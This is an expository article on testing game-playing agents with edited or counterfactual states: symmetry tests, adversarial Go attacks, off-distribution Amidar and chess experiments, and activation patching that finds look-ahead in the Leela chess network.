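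Most of the successful new attacks were again cyclic, but the ring was a different size or had different stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the networks' defences against one variant did not work well against another. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent the cyclic shape as a feature. Results of complete games can't quite establish that, because a network might represent the ring and still misjudge its safety. A more direct test would rearrange the stones inside a ring without changing the correct move or the result, then compare the network's outputs.

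### Swapping lanes and players

In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) applied symmetry tests to an agent's predictions. They adapted CheckList, a method that tests language software on many examples generated by rules. Their agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy units that march along a top or bottom lane towards the enemy's bases. It plans with a learned model that predicts the state of the game 30 seconds ahead, and then repeats this from each predicted state.

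The rules are the same for each lane and each player, so Lam and colleagues swapped the lanes or the players in copies of game states, ran the model on the copies and compared its predictions with those for the original states. In one example, the model predicted a different number of marines for a lane after the swap. Because the test examines predictions, it can expose a fault in the model even when the agent chooses a sensible move. But Lam and colleagues give only examples of these failures and do not report how common they were.

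The paper reports error counts for simpler rules that can be checked without an edited copy. For example, a base's health can never increase, yet in one game that the agent lost, its model predicted a clear increase for the enemy's top base in 26,540 of 103,520 transitions. For the agent's own top base, the figure was 2,403. The two bases were in different situations, so this gap doesn't show that the model treats the players differently. Checking the same rule on copies with the players swapped would give a fair comparison. The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against other programs, so frequent errors of this kind did not prevent good results.

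The tester can also be wrong. Lam and colleagues asked seven graduate students to write rules for the agent, and 16 of their 126 rules were invalid, meaning that a correct agent would have failed those tests.

### What a failure rules out

If an agent treats two truly equivalent states differently, something other than the proposed feature affects its behaviour, so the claim that it uses only that feature is false. The agent may still rely heavily on the feature. This result alone does not show what else the agent uses, or that the other influence matters in ordinary play, since an agent may respond oddly to an edited state just because the state is unfamiliar.

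An earlier study found that Stockfish often evaluates a position and its mirror image differently, and presented this as evidence of faults. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result, then looked for the reason in Stockfish's source code. Their paper shows how easily one could guess the wrong cause of such differences.

Mirroring the board changes the order in which Stockfish examines the legal moves, which can affect which lines it explores and which it abandons. Martin and colleagues made Stockfish use matching orders for the original and the colour-swapped mirror image. In searches 10 half-moves deep, this eliminated 95.4 percent of the differences in random positions and 64 percent in positions from real games. In searches 20 half-moves deep, it eliminated only about 10 percent in random positions and 5 percent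 in positions from real games, although it reduced around half of the differences to less than 0.4.

The differences at depth 10 are mostly not a sign that Stockfish's evaluation favours one side of the board. The developers could make the order symmetrical, but Martin and colleagues argue that this would slow the program without making it play better.

Reading a neural network's source code won't reveal the cause, so the researcher has to propose one and test it with further edits. For the Go programs, the researcher could keep the board the same and change only which move came last. If the network's choice changes as predicted, the last move is at least part of the explanation.

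### Success rates and failure rates

Lan and colleagues counted a game as a success for the attack if they found a single error anywhere in it. The average game offered about 600,000 edited states to search. If each state independently had a probability p of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in a game would be

1 − (1 − p)^600,000

With p = 1/100,000, this is 99.8 percent, so a network could handle 99.999 percent of the edits correctly and still fail in almost every game.

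In the table of Go results, the attack had the same success rate against CGI and KataGo, finding value errors in every game, but it needed an average of 40 network evaluations for CGI and 6,152 for KataGo. These averages aren't failure rates, because the search starts from the end of each game and stops at the first error.

Fluri and colleagues compared random and adversarial search. The adversarial search used a genetic algorithm, which kept the boards that Leela evaluated least consistently, altered and recombined them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. They set Leela to search 1,600 positions and tested 50,000 boards with each method. Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.75 for 0.01 percent of the random boards and for 0.08 to 0.2 percent of the boards from three adversarial runs. But differences above 0.05 were more common among the random boards (15 percent) than among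 the adversarial ones (about 9 percent). The adversarial percentages describe only the boards this algorithm produced, and a different algorithm would give different percentages.

A search for large disagreements can also find the examiner's mistakes. If the examiner misjudges a few edited states out of hundreds of thousands, and the program under test judges them correctly, the program will appear to be wrong about them. The hint and the amateur players reduced this risk in the Go study. Tests that use an exact symmetry avoid the risk because they have no examiner.

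Adversarial search is better than random sampling for finding a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an agent always treats equivalent states alike. To estimate how often an agent fails, a researcher should test random edits to the kind of positions that matter and report every result. If 3,000 random edits produce no failures, the true failure rate for such edits is below 0.1 percent, with about 95 percent confidence.

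## Is a strange response a finding or an artefact of a strange state?

A legal edit that changes only the intended feature can still produce an off-distribution state, one unlike those the agent saw in training. The network computes an output for any input, but training corrects its outputs only for the states that come up. An odd move in an unfamiliar state may therefore result only from the unfamiliarity, and so may a move that the hypothesis predicted.

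Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise this objection for programs that classify text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Researchers often measure a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker and recording how far the program's confidence falls. Hase and colleagues imagine a program that has learned to label single words as positive or negative. When its only word is replaced, the program receives just the marker, which never appeared in its training data. Its output then depends largely on the network's design, the training settings and the random seed that fixed its initial weights. The importance score therefore depends largely on these too, although people take it to describe what the program learned from its data.

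The same could happen with an unfamiliar game state, where an agent trained identically except for the random seed might respond quite differently. A control edit helps only if it makes the state about as unfamiliar as the test edit does. In the T-maze with grass and sand floors, moving the pill alone produces a kind of maze that agent A had never seen, but changing the floor as well produces an ordinary maze.

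### An Amidar agent that stands still

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the valid states of a game by how a trained agent could come to be in them:

- On-policy states arise when the agent plays as it normally does.
- Off-policy states are ones the agent could reach by other moves but almost never does.
- Unreachable states are valid, but no sequence of moves leads to them from the start.

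The researchers tested all three in Amidar, a game in which the player fills each line segment of the board by travelling along it. They trained their agents by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward for each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. To produce off-policy states, they let a person or another agent play first, or made the trained agent take 10 or 20 random actions, before the trained agent began choosing its own actions.

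To produce unreachable states, they edited the game before the first move. For example, they marked a segment as already filled. A player can fill that segment in ordinary play, but doing so takes time, and the enemies move meanwhile. To check that a good score was still possible, they also trained a separate agent on each kind of edited game:

| Edit before the game starts | Reward of the agent trained on such games, relative to the standard agent in the ordinary game |
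|---|---|
| Add a line segment | 94% |
| Start the player somewhere else | 90% |
| Fill one to four segments | 77% |
| Move one enemy up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The standard agent did worst when segments were already filled or the player started somewhere else. It mostly stood still, and it often died without completing a single segment. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though the edit had brought it closer to finishing the level. Agents trained on these edited games did well, so the games were not too hard. We can't rule out that the games with enemies removed were too hard, because even the agent trained on them scored badly.

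Witty and colleagues also compared the network's expectations with what happened:

value error = estimated future reward − reward the agent went on to collect

In ordinary games, the errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. The network consistently overestimated its future reward in the off-policy and unreachable states, by more in the unreachable ones.

If this agent always heads for the nearest unfilled segment, filling that segment should send it to another one. If it stands still instead, it has no such general rule, but we learn little about how it chooses a route in an ordinary game.

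In the dissertation *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022), one of the same researchers, concludes that agents like this one are hard to explain by asking what they would do in altered states. Lee's example uses two states in a grid with a wall, neither of which the agent normally visits. With perfect play, the goal can be reached from one state but not the other, so comparing them could show how the wall affects the agent's decisions. The trained agent had learned the best route from the start but failed to reach the goal from either state. This shows that the agent fails to distinguish the two states, but not what part, if any, the wall plays in its decisions on the route it has mastered.

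### A chess network outside its training data

Unfamiliar states don't always cause such a breakdown. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's preferred moves without searching ahead. They started with about 528 million positions and removed the 2.5 million or so that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. Researchers rarely know exactly what an agent has seen, but here they could be sure these positions were new to the network.

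| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with signs of promotion | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

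Nothing in the program forced the network to choose legal moves, yet it nearly always did. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, and each time it moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to shield its own king. The quality of its moves declined much more. Part of that decline may come from the positions themselves, because Stockfish's first choice is a stricter standard when many moves are good. Mészáros and colleagues point out that a starting position allows several good openings. The puzzles make a fairer comparison because each normally has one clearly best move, and on them the network's agreement with Stockfish fell by less than three percentage points.

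The evidence from complete games of Chess960 is mixed. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. On the chess server Lichess, it was rated above 48.5 percent of players at ordinary chess and 42.9 percent at Chess960, a much smaller drop. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and so lose some strength when the pieces are shuffled. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) had reported a bigger fall with a smaller network, from a rating of 2054 to 1539, and attributed it to the unfamiliar positions.

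A response to an off-distribution state can still be meaningful, depending on what is being tested. A researcher could reasonably use a board with three queens to test whether the network has learned how queens move. The same board would be a poor test of how it weighs an attack against a defence, unless the researcher had first checked that the network still plays well from that position.

### Why some tests need unfamiliar states

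When two features coincide in every training state, as floor and pill did for agent A, any state that separates them had zero probability in training and is therefore off-distribution. But only such a state can show which feature the agent follows. If we reject all unfamiliar states as evidence, we can't answer that question.

Agents are also likely to go wrong when features coincide. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes a set of training states in which the background colour correlates with the best action. A policy trained only on those states will probably learn to rely on the colour, because nothing in them penalises it for doing so.

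Hase and colleagues, despite their objection, accept that in a single trained network the change in input undoubtedly caused the change in output. A network trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different network. A researcher may therefore conclude that this agent, in this altered state, acts differently because of the edit. If the response also follows a specific pattern that the hypothesis predicts, as agent A's turns did in mismatched mazes, general confusion becomes a poor explanation.

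What the agent relies on in ordinary play is harder to establish, because both features are then present and it may be using both. The T-maze figures illustrate this. In matched mazes, the log odds that agent A would turn to the pill's side were about 5.5. In mismatched mazes, they were about −2.5. Suppose the floor and the pill make separate contributions, f and p, which simply add up:

f + p = 5.5

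p − f = −2.5

Then f is 4.0 and p is 1.5. On this account, the pill supplies more than a quarter of the log odds in ordinary mazes, so agent A doesn't ignore it. But the agent might ignore the pill and be less decisive in strange mazes. Both accounts fit the two measurements equally well. To choose between them, we would need something like a maze with a pill and a neutral floor, which is also unfamiliar.

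The result is a warning about what will happen if someone uses agent A where the floor and the pill can conflict. It doesn't show that the agent makes mistakes in ordinary mazes.

### Checking for an artefact

A researcher can search game records for natural pairs, which are two states that differ in the feature and little else. These states aren't artificial, because they occurred in play. But close matches are rare, even in a simple game. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, recorded 25 million steps of Space Invaders. For a given state, they searched the recording for the most similar state in which the agent chose a different action. Sometimes the best match had many more or fewer enemies, or came from just after the game had restarted.

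Pairs of naturally occurring states can also differ in ways the researcher hasn't noticed. If two features always occur together, no game record contains a pair that differs in only one of them.

Researchers can also try to reach the edited state, or one very like it, by legal play, either by replaying the game with a few different moves or by letting another player steer it there. If the agent responds in the same way, they can rule out faults such as an inconsistent move history. But a state that can be reached legally may still be new to the agent. The chess positions with three queens were reachable in ordinary chess but new to the network, and the Amidar agent overestimated its prospects even in states reached through legal play.

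Researchers can also score how typical a state is. Witty and colleagues measured how far their network's last-layer activations for each edited state were from those for the training states. The agent generally did worse in more distant states, and some of the largest distances came from the edits that left it motionless.

A short distance is no guarantee, though. Witty and colleagues note that a network could also fail by treating importantly different states as the same, in which case their activations would look ordinary. The distance may also reflect something irrelevant to the test. When Lee plotted the activations from one run, their arrangement seemed to depend mainly on when in the game each state occurred.

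A large distance from the usual activations doesn't prove that the response is an artefact, either. If a network represents two features separately and they have always coincided, an edit that changes only one of them should produce unusual activations. A researcher who discarded every edit with unusual activations might discard exactly the cases where the network had detected the change. It would be better to use the distance to choose control edits that are about as unusual as the target edits, and then compare the responses.

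Letting the agent play on after the edit can help show whether it is pursuing a different goal or has broken down. The CoinRun agent kept playing skilfully when the coin was elsewhere, whereas the Amidar agent mostly stood still. The value error provides some further evidence, since a large one means the network predicted the agent's return poorly.

The outcome of the whole game can hide both a bad response to the edit and a good one. An agent may respond with one meaningless move, then return to familiar states and finish with a normal score. Or it may respond sensibly and die later for an unrelated reason. The first few actions are therefore worth recording as well as the final score. Skilful play shows that the agent can still function after the edit, but not that it used the hypothesised feature.

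The check that takes the most compute is to retrain the agent with edited states. Hase and colleagues did the equivalent with text classifiers by adding a copy of every training example with most of its words removed. The classifiers became much more robust to missing words, and their accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. For the Amidar agent, starting each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled the reward in all the unreachable conditions. This suggests that lack of variety in training caused much of the original failure.

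However, the retrained agent is a different agent. If it trains on mazes where floor and pill disagree, it may well learn to follow the pill, as agent B did, and then we can't use it to learn what agent A was doing. One way round this is to vary the training mazes but keep the coincidence intact. For example, the new mazes could have unusual walls and floor patterns, while grass and sand still go with the same sides as before. If the new agent still follows the floor in mismatched mazes, a general reaction to strange-looking mazes is a less likely explanation.

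If several agents trained identically except for their random seeds all follow the floor, the result is not an accident of one set of initial weights. It could still come from the network's design, perhaps because the floor fills more of the image than the pill does. That would be a real fact about how these agents behave, but not something they learned from the rewards.

### Searching for the smallest change that flips the action

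In all of these checks, the researcher chooses the edit first and then observes the agent. Some methods instead start from a state and an action the agent did not take there, and search for the smallest change to the state that would make the agent take that action. The edited state is called a counterfactual state.

Olson and colleagues generate such states as images. One network compresses a game image into a short code and is trained to leave out information that would reveal the agent's choice of action. A second network redraws the image from this code and the agent's action probabilities. To produce a counterfactual state, the method alters the agent's activations step by step until the desired action becomes the most probable, then redraws the image with the new probabilities.

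In one study, 30 people rated images from Space Invaders from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real images averaged 4.97, generated images 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the method 1.93. Some of the generated images showed impossible situations, such as one from the submarine game Seaquest in which the player has two submarines, although the training images never showed more than one. An image like this has no underlying game state, so the agent can't continue playing from it.

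An image can also look right but fail to trigger the intended action. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed generated images back to five agents that played Pacman or Space Invaders. Images from Olson and colleagues' method triggered the intended action in only 17 to 28 percent of cases. The agents had five or six actions, so picking one at random would match the intended action 17 to 20 percent of the time.

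Huber and colleagues' own method groups recorded states by the agent's action and trains a network to translate images from one group to another. A second network classifies each result by whether it looks real and which action it belongs to. The translated images triggered the intended action in 46 to 70 percent of cases. The test may have underestimated both methods, because it gave each agent four copies of the same image instead of four successive ones. This made the scene motionless, which is itself an unusual input.

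People can find generated states helpful even when those states rarely trigger the intended action. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, and asked people to tell it from a normal agent. With the generated images, the share who succeeded rose from 57 to 90 percent. But when Huber and colleagues tested the same two agents, these images triggered the intended action less than a fifth of the time. People probably succeeded because the ship never moved in the images for the flawed agent. That is a useful clue about what the agent can't see, but it doesn't show that the other changes in the images would alter its behaviour.

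Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions instead of an image. The program starts from the current state x and tries sequences A that lead to a state where the agent would choose the desired action a′. It looks for the sequence with the lowest loss:

L(x, A, a′) = αR(x, A) + βF(x, A) + γS(x, A, a′)

R is the number of actions in the sequence. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions, so it is low for sequences typical of the agent. S is 1 minus the probability that the sequence ends in a state where the agent chooses a′, which matters in games that involve chance. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. The program then discards any state in which the agent doesn't choose a′.

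Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games. In one, the player has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. In the other, Frozen Lake, the player crosses a partly icy grid.

| | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the method produced a state | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
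| States that were realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| States that triggered the intended action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

RACCER scores perfectly by design because it visits only states that the game produces and keeps only those in which the agent takes the requested action, so it sometimes finds none. In the dragon game, it failed in 123 cases, although in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action. In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's states predicted the agent's actions correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those who saw the generated states.

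*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reported similar results for an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations, with each state described by 38 numbers. Only 82 percent of the states from GANterfactual-RL stayed within simple limits, such as a station holding no more bicycles than it has room for. All the states from three versions of RACCER did. One of these versions, RACCER-Rewind, changes the agent's earlier actions rather than its future ones, much like editing a list of moves. The RACCER versions took between 35 and 191 seconds to find each state, while GANterfactual-RL took less than a thousandth of a second after many hours of training.

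However, a realistic state may still contain many edits. The original version of RACCER changed about 31 percent of the 38 numbers on average, or roughly 12 of them, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 69 percent. With so many changes at once, we can't tell which one altered the agent's choice.

These methods also select states by the agent's response, so they will readily find quirks of the network as well as features it regularly uses. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that an imperceptible change to an image can change the agent's action. Counterfactual states are therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. If removing a ghost seems to change Pacman's direction, the researcher can remove ghosts from a new set of states and compare the results with control edits.

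Requiring realistic states also makes it harder to separate two features that have always coincided. No sequence of steps turns a grass floor into sand, so RACCER could never produce a mismatched T-maze. A generator that had learned to imitate ordinary mazes would tend to change the floor and the pill together. To find out whether agent A follows the floor or the pill, the experimenter has to build the unrealistic maze on purpose.

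## How do edited chess positions reveal look-ahead inside a network?

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on pairs of chess positions to find out where in the network a state edit takes effect. They studied only its policy network, without the search program that normally runs around it. The network processes each position once, through 15 layers. A slightly smaller version has played on Lichess at a rating above 2600, which is better than most amateurs.

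A network could learn to play chess well by learning which moves tend to work in which kinds of position. For example, it might favour any knight move that attacks two pieces at once. It could also use look-ahead, which here means that information about its later moves helps it choose the current one. Both methods often lead to the same move.

In one of the paper's puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's move separately, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, it should already use information about the rook's move to h4 when it chooses the knight move.

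### Copying activations between two positions

Leela keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and the squares exchange information at every layer. At the end, the network computes a move's probability from the activations on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also represents future moves on their own squares, and tested this with activation patching:

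1. Run Leela on the unedited ("clean") position and record the log odds of the correct move.
2. Make a small edit that turns this move into a bad one. Run Leela on the edited ("corrupted") position and save its activations.
3. Run Leela on the clean position again, but at one layer, replace the activations of one square with those saved from the same square and layer.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and record how far the log odds of the correct move have fallen.
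5. Repeat this for every square and layer, which makes 960 combinations.

If replacing the activations on h4 makes the knight move much less likely, those activations must have held information that differs between the two positions and that later layers used. This test can't detect information that is the same in both positions, however important, so the choice of edit determines what patching can find.

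An edit that tests for look-ahead should spoil the later moves but leave the first move looking as attractive as before. In the example, the edit is on h6, a square on the file where the rook gives mate.

### Choosing the puzzles and the edits

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. They wanted puzzles that simple rules of thumb would not solve, so they compared Leela with a much weaker network that has 390,000 adjustable parameters instead of 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10 percent to any of the player's moves in the line, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50 percent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that the line was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5 percent. (Two later studies of the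 same network give the weak network's thresholds as 5 and 70 percent, so the actual filter may have been stricter than the paper states.)

According to the published conference version, Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves because they had to know which future moves to look for. When Leela fails, its look-ahead could follow any of many wrong lines.

For each puzzle, their program generated a few hundred candidate edits by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It discarded illegal positions, then applied three more filters:

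| An edit passes if | Reason |
|---|---|
| Leela's probability for the correct move falls below 10 percent | If Leela still likes the move, patching has no effect to trace |
| The weak network's log odds for that move fall by at most 0.2 | A larger fall usually means the edit spoils the move in an obvious way, such as by placing an enemy pawn that attacks the knight's new square |
| Leela's chance of winning minus its chance of losing rises by at most 0.1 | A larger rise usually means the edit has made some other move extremely good, such as capturing an undefended queen |

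Among the edits that passed, the program chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least overall.

The first two filters require very different responses from the two networks. Leela's probability has to fall from at least 50 percent to below 10 percent, a drop of more than 2.2 in log odds. A drop of 0.2 in the weak network's log odds would only lower its probability from, for example, 10 percent to about 8.3 percent. The second filter also excludes any edit that makes the correct move illegal, because the weak network would then give that move zero probability.

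### Effects on the squares of future moves

In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the edited square, as expected, because the inputs differ there. In the last layers, the largest effect was at the first move's target square, where the piece lands. This is also expected, because the network computes the move's probability from that square.

The middle layers provide the evidence for look-ahead. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. If the move had a probability of 50 percent, its log odds would fall from 0 to −1.88, and its new probability would be

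1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

The same shift would take a move from 90 percent to about 58.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the remaining squares, about 61 in each puzzle. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a move's probability from 50 to 37 percent. This comparison favors the other squares, because it uses whichever one had the largest effect in each puzzle, while the third move's target square was fixed in advance.

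The opponent's reply, the second move, did not show a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. Alternatively, removing information about the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### A connection from the third move to the first

Information about h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches g6. Components called attention heads carry information between squares in this kind of network. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight determines how much one square receives from the other. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers.

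When Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. When they set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 weights to zero instead had a much smaller effect.

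This test doesn't use the edited position, so its support for the patching result doesn't depend on how the program chose the edits, though it still depends on the choice of puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues also tested whether Leela considers what happens after the third move. Many of Leela's heads mainly connect squares that a particular piece could move between. They identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's move but not what the rook would attack next. In 60 percent of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random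 square, had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. Given the first move's target square, the probe scores every square y as a possible target of the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

Here h_y is the list of activations on square y, h_1 is the list on the first move's target square, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. On puzzles held back from training, it was right 92 percent of the time using activations from after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right only 15 percent of the time.

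### What the filters gain and what they cost

Without the weak network, most edits would probably have spoiled the correct move for simple reasons, and patching would then have shown where Leela detects an attacked square or a missing piece. The filters favour edits whose importance the weak network misses, and look-ahead is most likely to matter for those edits.

However, Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weak network, so it could have learned many more patterns as well as a way of looking ahead. The filters select for anything Leela responds to and the weak network doesn't, which could be these extra patterns rather than look-ahead.

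The selected puzzles are also unusual because the first two moves land on the same square in 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent in the original collection. This usually happens when the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The effects were weaker in the puzzles without this overlap, where zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the average of 1.88 would probably be smaller in ordinary positions.

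The program also chose the edits partly by how Leela responded to them, which causes selection bias, but this bias affects patching less. Replacing the activations on all 64 squares at some layer would give the later layers exactly what they received for the edited position, so the probability of the correct move would drop below 10 percent. Selecting edits this way therefore guarantees a large total effect, but it does not guarantee that so much of the effect will come from the third move's target square.

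A control edit would strengthen the result. One could change another square on the h-file while leaving the mate intact, then patch h4 from that position. If the log odds barely moved, the original effect would depend on losing the mate and not just on a change to the file.

Even then, the network might have learned the whole combination as one pattern, with a knight that can reach g6, a rook that can reach h4 and a king on the h-file. To recognize that pattern, it would still need information about whether the rook can reach h4, which it could store on h4. The experiments show that information about the third move affects the first, but not that Leela plays through the moves in order. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works.

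### An edited position with no past

The original Leela takes earlier boards as input, but an edited position has no real history. Before retraining the network to do without one, Jenner and colleagues tried filling the earlier boards with zeros, repeating the current board, and making up a legal but meaningless history. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. An effect that seemed to come from the edit might therefore have come from the substitute history.

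Retraining removed this risk, and the retrained network was as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games between the two. The attention heads studied earlier seemed to do the same jobs as before, though this was only an informal impression. The main results therefore concern a slightly altered network.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* returned to the original network. Lichess takes its puzzles from real games, so the researchers could download each game and supply the true history. For an edited position, they kept the history of the unedited one, so the last step in the record is not a legal move. They repeated the patching with the current board in every history slot, and again with Jenner and colleagues' retrained network. The results followed the same pattern each time.

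Each of these methods has a different flaw. One uses an inconsistent history, another uses a history in which nothing moves, and the third alters the network's weights. It is therefore unlikely that all three produced the same false pattern.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* applies the same methods to later moves in the line. It sorts puzzles by where the pieces land, numbering each new square in order. The example with the knight and rook is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

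The effects varied greatly between these groups. For the third move, patching its target square had the largest effect in 112 puzzles, a smaller one in 123 puzzles and the smallest in 122 puzzles, where the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved. The same order held for the fifth move. Patching its target square had a large effect in 11223 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles. A researcher who had tested only 11233 puzzles might have concluded that Leela never looks ahead to the fifth move.

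For the seventh move, patching had a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. This seems to be about as far as Leela's look-ahead goes. In some groups of positions, L12H12 also carried information to the first move's target square from the fifth move's, and a little from the seventh's. It mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines. This suggests that Leela uses some of the same components for near and distant moves, but doesn't use one procedure for every kind of position.

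Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. The later study examined alternatives, which required positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent, and gives a fairly high probability to one continuation after each. Only about 600 of roughly four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the edits had to suit both lines.

Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the *other* line. We would expect this if information about each continuation supports the first move that leads to it. The effects were small, though, and each group of puzzles contained between 36 and 111 examples. The result suggests that Leela represents both lines, but it doesn't show that the network compares how they end. According to the paper, the study also cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated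 pattern matching.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Leela solved or nearly solved all of these puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles that it gets wrong. To see which move the network favours after each layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the policy output.

In one puzzle, the solution is to sacrifice a rook by capturing on g4. This move had a probability of 88 percent after layer 10 but 12 percent in Leela's final output, where a safer rook move ranked first with 40 percent. The researchers found 8,648 such puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the output. They also required Leela to give more than 50 percent to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so that it could follow the winning line after the first move.

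These puzzles needed a different filter for the edits. A probability below 10 percent means little if the correct move was already near that level, so the researchers required each edit to lower the move's log odds by at least 1.0. Each edit also had to make the position worse for the player.

| | Puzzles Leela solves | Puzzles solved only in middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
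| Share with a suitable edit | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move's target square | 90% | 79% |
| Leela's average estimate of its chance of winning | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| The same estimate after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

Leela still showed look-ahead on the puzzles it failed. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds more than the same replacement did on 95 percent of random squares. About 5 percent of puzzles would pass this test by chance, but 85.9 percent of the 5,597 usable puzzles passed.

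They also tested whether the provisional solutions depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 that links the third move to the first removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of the puzzles. Zeroing all the head's other weights did so in 9.8 percent. Cutting the matching connection in a second head, in addition to the third-to-first link in L12H12, raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 percent. Both are minimum estimates of how often the solution needs look-ahead, since the information may also travel by other routes.

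The researchers found that Leela's late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and limit the opponent's threats, which may explain why the correct move disappears. This preference is sensible in most games, but it works against a winning sacrifice. In 87.3 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. To test the explanation, the researchers steered the network by adding the same fixed change to its activations in every position. The change reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, and Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously solved only in its middle layers.

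This is strong evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that Leela had fully worked out the solution in 71.7 percent of them. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4 percent of those that a middle layer had solved, and solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Part of the improvement probably comes from bolder play in general, which suits puzzles because so many of their solutions are sacrifices. Steering led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had failed before, but also to fail 129 it had solved.

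### When an edit leaves the move unchanged

In the puzzle with the rook sacrifice, the sacrifice was Leela's leading move for most of the calculation. If a researcher edited the position so that the sacrifice no longer worked, Leela might play the same safe rook move before and after the edit. Someone who compared only those moves could wrongly conclude that the network had never detected the sacrifice.

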